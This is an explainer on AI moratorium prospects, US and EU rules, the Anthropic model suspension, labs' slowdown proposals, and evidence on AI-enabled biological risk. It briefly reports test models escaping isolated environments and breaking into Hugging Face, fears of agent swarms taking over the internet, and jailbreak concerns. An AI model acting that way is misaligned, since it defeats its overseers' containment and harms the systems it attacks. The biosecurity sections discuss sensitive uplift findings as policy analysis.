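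Public concern has also given neither American party much reason to act. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. American polls do not measure opinion in China, where the leadership does not have to win a competitive election.

### Will a pause happen?

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. Chan gave no probability, and Trump later promised guardrails, but the forecast still looks sound. Trump's term lasts until January 2029, and a binding global moratorium before then would require him to reverse his position and Xi to accept limits that China has not offered. A narrower agreement on testing or incidents is much more likely.

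Commentators most often suggest that a disaster could change governments' minds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, speaking to VOA about military AI, expects deadly mistakes to recur until a catastrophic error "forces everyone to reconsider". Sanders worries about an event on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic.

Smaller incidents have had some effect, but they have not persuaded either government to stop. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta have admitted to similar intrusions. Sanders' office used these cases to justify the bill, and the incidents made the hotline seem more urgent. Still, all three companies kept developing new models.

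A worse incident would make a halt more attractive if both governments concluded that nobody could control the technology. But if one of them blamed the other for an attack, or thought the other had merely been careless, it might decide it needed a bigger lead. An early, credible explanation through the incident channel could affect which conclusion they reached.

Campaigners hope public pressure will bring about a moratorium without a disaster happening first. The group Irreplaceable has just launched a campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and costing at least $1 million. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that support for unrestricted development will "break dramatically" once it starts to break. The nuclear movement never won a freeze, but Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles. The 2028 US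 presidential race may give campaigners a better chance, since several possible candidates have published plans for AI.

Cheaper verification would remove one of the best reasons for refusing. It would also let politicians who distrust China support an agreement without asking voters to trust that China is complying. But it would do little by itself to persuade a leader who thinks the risk is small or that a lead is worth almost any risk.

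Agreement could become harder if Chinese companies caught up with American ones. Chan thinks Trump feels free to discuss AI safety with China because he is confident that the United States is ahead. Trump might lose that confidence if the lead disappeared. Cheating would also be harder to deter, as it is between near-equal rivals in Gan's model.

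## How fast and how unregulated is AI development without a moratorium?

Without a moratorium, AI development is fast but partly regulated, although people on both sides of the debate often assume it would be unregulated. Developers already have some legal duties, and in June 2026 the US government took a frontier model away from all its users within about a day. Very little of this regulation limits training, which is what a moratorium would stop.

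### How fast is it?

AI models write about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations commentary *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic reported in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that its average engineer now ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. At OpenAI, machines do 3.1 days of work for each day a researcher works, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

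These figures measure activity, and an engineer can ship far more code without the models improving any faster. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, dismissed the June claims as part of a "hype train", Scientific American reported. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since produced better evidence by reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago, largely because AI is helping, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

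In November OpenAI published a measure that AI companies usually keep secret. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next token, meaning the next word or fragment of text. For a test text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and Σ sums over all N tokens. A lower score is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives the scores below, which were measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The third column converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

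| Model or period | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Recent milestone | 0.76 | 47% | Regular solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |

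Small changes in the score can therefore accompany very large changes in ability. The score can also miss large improvements. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the progress in that period came after pre-training. The score then improved quickly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. That looks like acceleration, although the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test sample is small.

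Dario Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by six to 12 months at most in nearly all cases, and that the leading US companies are a few months apart, WPXI reported. Amodei runs one of those companies and used the figures to argue that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, so they are not a neutral estimate. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the delay before anyone can download a model comparable to today's best is probably similar, or somewhat longer if those companies keep their best work private. On these figures, a safeguard that exists only on American models would delay access to a comparable model without it by about a year.

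### What rules do developers face?

| Rule | Status | What it asks of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding for models on the EU market | Test the largest models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Binding once in force, as California's has been since January 2026 | Publish safety procedures, report critical incidents |
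| Chinese rules on generative AI | Binding for services offered to the public in China | Pass a security assessment and register before launch, control content |
| US executive order, June 2, 2026 | Voluntary | Give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release |
| White House Accord, September 29, 2026 | Voluntary | Set up internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and board oversight |

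The EU has the strongest of these rules. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the same threshold as in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill. Under the AI Act's timetable, since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover and order a model off the European market. But the Act mostly concerns models that companies offer in Europe. It would not prevent an American company from training a more capable model in the US and using it only for its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

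The American state laws are mainly about transparency. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported all three, but he now thinks transparency is no longer enough and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. The penalties are also small. California's law caps them at $1 million per violation, while investors value Anthropic at roughly $1 trillion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California and kept a separate one for its own decisions. This suggests that a company could comply with such a law without changing much.

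China requires a company to pass a government assessment before it launches a chatbot for the public, which makes its rules stricter than America's in that respect. But the rules mostly cover chatbots' output, and the main regulation exempts models that are developed but not offered to the public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train as large a model as its chips allow.

Federal oversight of AI in the United States is almost entirely voluntary. A draft of the June order would have given the government 90 days with a new model before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump postponed signing it after objections from the industry, including from his former AI adviser David Sacks, and that the final version cut the period to 30 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)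 reports that certain operators of critical infrastructure would also get early access. More than three months later, campaigners were still asking the White House, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish the framework for these reviews.

The written commitments in the White House Accord go further. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models during training as well as after release, including for biological and chemical threats. Trump called the agreement morally binding and said companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the agreement has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

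CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the White House and the companies added on December 3. By December 31, each company should have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and should announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. The Accord does not require a company to stop training if an audit goes badly.

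### Did the government shut down Anthropic's models?

On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for everybody. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this was necessary to ensure compliance. Accounts of what happened differ because the order was narrower than its effect. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) is right that the government did not order a general shutdown. But the order made one close to unavoidable, because a company with hundreds of millions of users could hardly check everyone's nationality overnight.

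The two models have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable has more safeguards because Anthropic designed it for general use. Officials feared that attackers could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence about a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

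About two weeks into the suspension, the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30, 18 days after issuing it, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The company had added software to block more cybersecurity requests, and it promised the government early access to future models. It was unclear which changes had persuaded officials, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business, 2026).

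The episode weakens one of the objections Brookings raised in 2023, that no US agency had clear legal authority to order a halt. Officials used existing export controls, which needed no vote in Congress. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's summary, describes this as the first known use of its kind. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The "voluntary" review in the June order looks less voluntary after that, since a company that refuses early access has reason to fear harsher action.

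However, the order restricted only access to finished models. Anthropic kept the models and could keep training new ones, although barring foreign employees from its best tools would presumably have slowed the work. Anthropic complied, so no court decided whether the order was lawful. The government also published no standard that would let another company predict when it might receive a similar order. Washington can evidently stop the sale of an American model very quickly. Stopping research inside the company would take a different order, and nothing in the June case would help stop research at a laboratory in China.

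### What have the companies offered?

In its June report on AI that builds AI, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development. It promised to spend the following months working out with governments and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown was possible.

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". One signatory, Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even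 today's rate", according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

On September 6, Pachocki wrote in stronger terms that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. It later disclosed that it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month for safety and security work.

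In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models, he argued, are worth studying, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

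The essay proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with legal help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI made a similar commitment. But Mowshowitz finds that evaluators have not received the full access promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

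On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that legislation should contain five things:

- risk assessments;
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models;
- evaluators inside the companies;
- a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors, initially 60 to 90 days;
- a halt to training or deployment at set levels of capability unless safety has improved to match.

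Anthropic's own commitments are much smaller. Its voluntary waiting period is 14 days and exempts work on alignment and security. It also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical software blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date, so nobody can confirm the delay. But Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, so there probably was some delay. Embedded evaluators with good access could settle such questions in future.

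In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) estimates how much time the 14-day wait would gain. He supposes that six more generations of models separate us from AI that its developers can no longer stop. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then gain 84 days, while the proposed legal wait would gain 360 to 540 days, which is within the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Both totals are probably too high, because researchers would keep using the previous model while they waited.

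The six-week delay also looks small compared with METR's estimate. A company advancing twice as fast as last year could stop completely for six weeks and still advance about 1.8 times as fast over the whole year. Anthropic has delayed only one stage of training for one model.

OpenAI made its proposals in the same two weeks. On November 22, Pachocki suggested that companies agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measures, and cross it only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed limiting how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence. They said this limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported them saying that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence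 than surrender human control over the future.

A perplexity limit would have one advantage over the compute caps in the draft treaty, because it would register at least some of the gains from better algorithms. But it would not capture gains made after pre-training, and scores from different companies are hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Outsiders also cannot check a score based on a company's private code. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that Pachocki had not specified the milestone or who would verify it. OpenAI would leave the limits to an agreement between laboratories, whereas Amodei wants them in law, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

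### Is a pause "infeasible and undesirable"?

Amodei still rejects a pause in those words. The November essay gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing that it was possible to do so safely.

The first reason is a good argument against a halt by American companies alone. Mowshowitz replies that it doesn't apply to a pause that includes China, and that Amodei should say plainly whether such a pause would be desirable. In February, Amodei conditionally supported slowing down, but the November essay leaves unclear whether he would welcome a complete stop on the same terms. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is more secure than Amodei suggests, since a Chinese company that caught up might still struggle to advance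 the frontier on its own.

Amodei's own numbers complicate the point about China. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. The proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days, repeated over six generations of models, could use up all of it. Amodei's answer is to slow China, mainly through tighter controls on chips. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slowing American development would probably slow them somewhat too. Still, if the United States can keep its lead despite the legal wait, a somewhat longer pause seems possible.

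A pause would delay new medicines and other advances, and some people who might have lived would die. How much that matters depends on how long the pause lasts and how much existing models could still do in the meantime. The third reason matters most, because the benefits of a technology that escapes human control would not last. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would recognise that it could not.

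Häggström compares the AI companies to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In his comparison, Amodei proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to about 85, when the driver ought to stop. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. That is a reasonable moral position, but a leading company's stopping would directly delay AI development very little if another company is only a few months behind. Its practical value would depend on whether the shock persuaded governments or rivals to follow.

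Representative Greg Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Common Dreams (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, as complaining that Anthropic has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. As an easy test, Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

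Amodei and Casar both want a law that could stop some training. Amodei's plan would let development continue until a model failed a test, while Casar's bill would stop it until the government had written safety rules and would permanently ban work on superintelligence. The choice between them depends heavily on how good the tests are. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a new model might become. If they are right, judging models one at a time would let companies continue much as before, but with official approval.

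## What has AI changed so far about biological risk?

It has been hard to judge how dangerous a new model is, even in biology, where developers and outside researchers have been testing models for years. AI could raise biological risk by helping people with no laboratory experience, by helping trained biologists, or by designing organisms and molecules that do not exist in nature. The evidence for these three differs a lot. For the first two, the question is how much more AI helps than a search engine, textbooks and videos do.

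### Do chatbots help novices?

AI models help novices a great deal in written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions on working out why experiments went wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading virologists averaged 22% on portions of it, novices with chatbots scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices attempted eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the models'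 best performance.

Answering questions is much easier than growing anything in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt to measure that difference. The non-profit Active Site ran the study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half came from biological fields, so many of them probably knew some of the theory.

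Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The chatbot group could use any frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was harmless. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

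The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Measure | Chatbots and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' planning assumption, core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Outside forecast, core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result, core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Actual result, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
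| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

Chatbots made no clear difference to the main result. The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with chatbots cutting success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With only nine successful participants, the trial does not prove that chatbots don't help.

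Some results suggested a benefit. The chatbot group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, with an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

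Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, and the chatbot group had a lower opinion of its tools in the eighth week than in the second. Participants who used chatbots more did no better at growing cells.

### Bad hands or bad advice?

One interpretation of the trial was that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and struggle to put into words. If so, better chatbots might make little difference. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* in November 2026, after researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the chatbot transcripts and the participants' notebooks.

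The reanalysis focused on DNA assembly, where the chatbot group had fallen behind at the final step. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had also requested wrong pieces, and then used those. In their last attempts, only 29 people used a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but 21% of the 56.

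The chatbots' mistakes were therefore a large part of the problem. If all 60 people had made a workable choice and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Most people with a workable plan still failed, so practical skill also mattered.

Such mistakes are easier for developers to fix than a novice's clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important errors and respond much better to badly written questions. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. SecureBio builds biological tests for AI developers and has long warned about this risk, but the notebooks are fairly direct evidence of what participants did.

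### What have developers found since?

Most participants in the trial relied on models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are now well over a year old and several generations behind today's best. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, so the newer evidence comes mainly from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish when they release a model.

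Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a known biological or chemical weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats the model as having reached only the lower threshold.

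The rating at the lower threshold is partly a precaution. In the card's summary, Anthropic states that the model has this capability, but in the detailed discussion it calls the question difficult and concludes that the model "may cross" the threshold. The evidence comes from computer-based tests. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable, and 0.58 on an updated version of the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 0.22.

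Other ratings have also been precautionary. Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent a "High" biological rating that year while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice. These ratings are reasonable grounds for adding safeguards, but they don't show that a novice could now succeed.

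Written tests are also becoming less useful for tracking progress. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower on the virology test than its predecessor, Mythos 5, which reached 0.59. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in such tests no longer show what new models can do. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk, so an unchanged average score could hide an important improvement.

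### Do chatbots help trained biologists?

Trained biologists probably gain more from AI, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 made overly optimistic plans, got some quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. It readily revised its plans when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch the errors, while others carried them forward.

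The biology experts who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated this model equal to or below it. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model the top score, which is for insights that only a world-leading specialist could provide.

In a separate exercise on defence, five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought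 the task would have been impossible without the model. With only five teams and no comparison group working without AI, the exercise is weak evidence that a competent biologist with a chatbot can now plan work far outside their own field.

Anthropic also asked scientists in its fellowship programme to try to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. The model contributed substantially to the designs, but the fellows needed their own expertise to get useful answers from it, and graders rated the plans only marginally feasible because they had major gaps.

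In its November card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported a further improvement. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which quotes the card at length, 13 of 16 participants in an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, that is 120 hours instead of 16. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached the higher threshold.

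That conclusion looks right on these results, and Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with it. But he complains that Anthropic has not explained what score would have changed its mind, and he doubts that this kind of testing will detect a dangerous model in advance. In June, Anthropic described its judgement on Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

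All of these exercises produced plans, ratings or estimates of time saved. No published trial seems to have tested whether chatbots make trained biologists more successful in the laboratory. This is a serious gap, because someone with laboratory skills needs much less help than a novice to become dangerous.

### Can AI design new viruses?

AI can design simple viruses that infect bacteria. In a study published in *Science* in August 2026, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo, the family of biological models that includes Evo 2, to write complete viral genomes. The team tried about 300 designs, making the DNA and testing whether the resulting viruses could infect bacteria. Sixteen of them worked, or roughly one in 20.

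A genome has to work as a whole, and a single badly placed change can disable it. The study is therefore much stronger evidence than a computer's prediction that a design should work. The viruses could also help doctors treat some drug-resistant infections by killing the bacteria that cause them.

Designing a virus that could cause a pandemic would be much harder than designing one that infects bacteria. Researchers using the AI model Evo started from a well-studied virus with one of the smallest known genomes, and they could quickly test their designs on bacteria. A human pathogen would have to enter human cells, survive the immune system and pass from one person to another. Most of these abilities can't be tested safely and quickly, and a model would have far less data to learn them from. Evo's developers also left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data.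 Nobody has publicly shown that AI can design a new virus that spreads between people.

Smaller designs are a nearer concern. Brian Hie, the Stanford researcher behind the work, said that newer versions of Evo can generate proteins that might help fight cancer but could also create new toxins, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). In 2025, researchers found that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past some DNA suppliers' screening software. The 2022 experiment that the Future of Life Institute cited produced computer designs for 40,000 toxic chemicals in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*. Someone would still have had to make and test them.

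Access to the best design tools may also become more unequal. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that companies are increasingly improving biological models with private data. Isomorphic Labs attributes large gains in its drug design system to unpublished data and methods, and the model developer Boltz is training on data from Pfizer. If this continues, the strongest tools could stay with wealthy companies, out of most attackers' reach. Outside scientists would also find it harder to learn what those tools can do.

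### Has anyone tried to misuse these models?

In September, Anthropic (2026) published a threat report on cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. According to WDBO, the report described unnamed users who apparently tried to get help with research that could have led to biological weapons. In one case, someone wanted help making a virus more harmful.

This is evidence of interest in dangerous work, though not of a successful weapon. Legitimate scientists can make similar requests, and a company may not be able to tell from a conversation what someone intends. Anthropic can monitor its own service, but nobody can monitor an open-weight model running on a private computer, so the number of reported cases is a poor guide to the total.

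Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project, bought materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism.

Tests by experts working with chatbot developers have been more worrying than the known cases of misuse. Stanford microbiologist David Relman told the New York Times that one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", according to SFist. The chatbot's developer added safeguards, but Relman considered them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say such answers repeat public information and don't enable real-world harm. But the written tests suggest that chatbots can help by gathering and explaining scattered information, even when each fact is already public.

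### How large is the risk?

Sceptics point out that biological attacks are very rare. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. Even with money and trained scientists, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed nobody in its biological attacks in the early 1990s, and it turned to nerve gas.

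The laboratory work is also hard. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Biologists have to work out why one delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next, which they can't learn entirely from a textbook. In the Active Site trial, only nine of 153 novices completed the core tasks, even though the tasks were simplified, the laboratory was stocked and the virus was harmless. An attacker would also need to obtain materials, set up a laboratory without attracting attention, complete the whole process and release the result effectively. MIT Technology Review found that a fair number of scientists think existing precautions are enough.

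Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people lump different skills together. They estimate that a novice can learn basic handling in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a full procedure in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. In their view, the simplest routes to harm mostly need basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things.

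The trial partly supports Jia and colleagues too. Organisers expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. But very few participants completed every task, and a degree in biology does not mean someone can produce a dangerous pathogen. Jia and colleagues argue persuasively that inexperience is a weak defence against a patient person, but less persuasively that the remaining obstacles are small. Chatbots are improving at troubleshooting, and automated laboratories may eventually do some of the work for people who lack the skill.

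Biological attacks may be rare because almost nobody wants to carry one out, or because the people who want to can't. Better AI will change little if the first explanation is right, but could change a great deal if the second is, so the history of attacks can't settle the argument. Dario Amodei holds the second view, and fears that AI will give malicious people of average ability the intelligence they lack. Both explanations are probably partly true. Even a very small number of capable attackers would matter, though, because a contagious pathogen could kill far more people than a conventional attack.

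The risk of an outbreak would rise by a smaller factor than uplift in the laboratory. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. The 2025 trial estimated 1.4-fold uplift, and the top of its uncertainty range was 2.6. The forecasters had no past AI-assisted attacks to learn from, but their answers suggest that the models of mid-2025 added fairly little risk by helping novices.

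Today's models probably add more, but how much more is uncertain. Sceptics and their critics could both learn a lot from a repeat of the trial that used 2026 models and included trained biologists. The new trial would have to be much larger. If about 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

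## Does the absence of a moratorium make biological defence more urgent?

Governments can't wait to find out exactly how much AI adds to biological risk, because many defences take years to build. With no moratorium in prospect, the argument for starting now goes roughly like this:

1. AI will keep getting better at biology, and its abilities will keep spreading.
2. More people will therefore be able to cause a serious outbreak.
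3. Good defences take years to put in place.
4. Many of them work whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate.
5. Governments should therefore start now, beginning with the defences they can finish soonest.

A moratorium would mostly affect the first premise. It would delay new abilities, which would leave more time for everything else.

### How good is the argument?

There is strong evidence that AI is getting better at biology, at least in tests. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that scores on an index combining several biological tests rise from one generation of models to the next, even when refusals count against a model.

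AI capabilities also spread quickly to open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions. None of these figures is specific to biology, but specialised biological models seem to spread at a similar pace. An earlier edition of NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* reports that Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 3 had an open-source competitor, Boltz-1, six months after its release.

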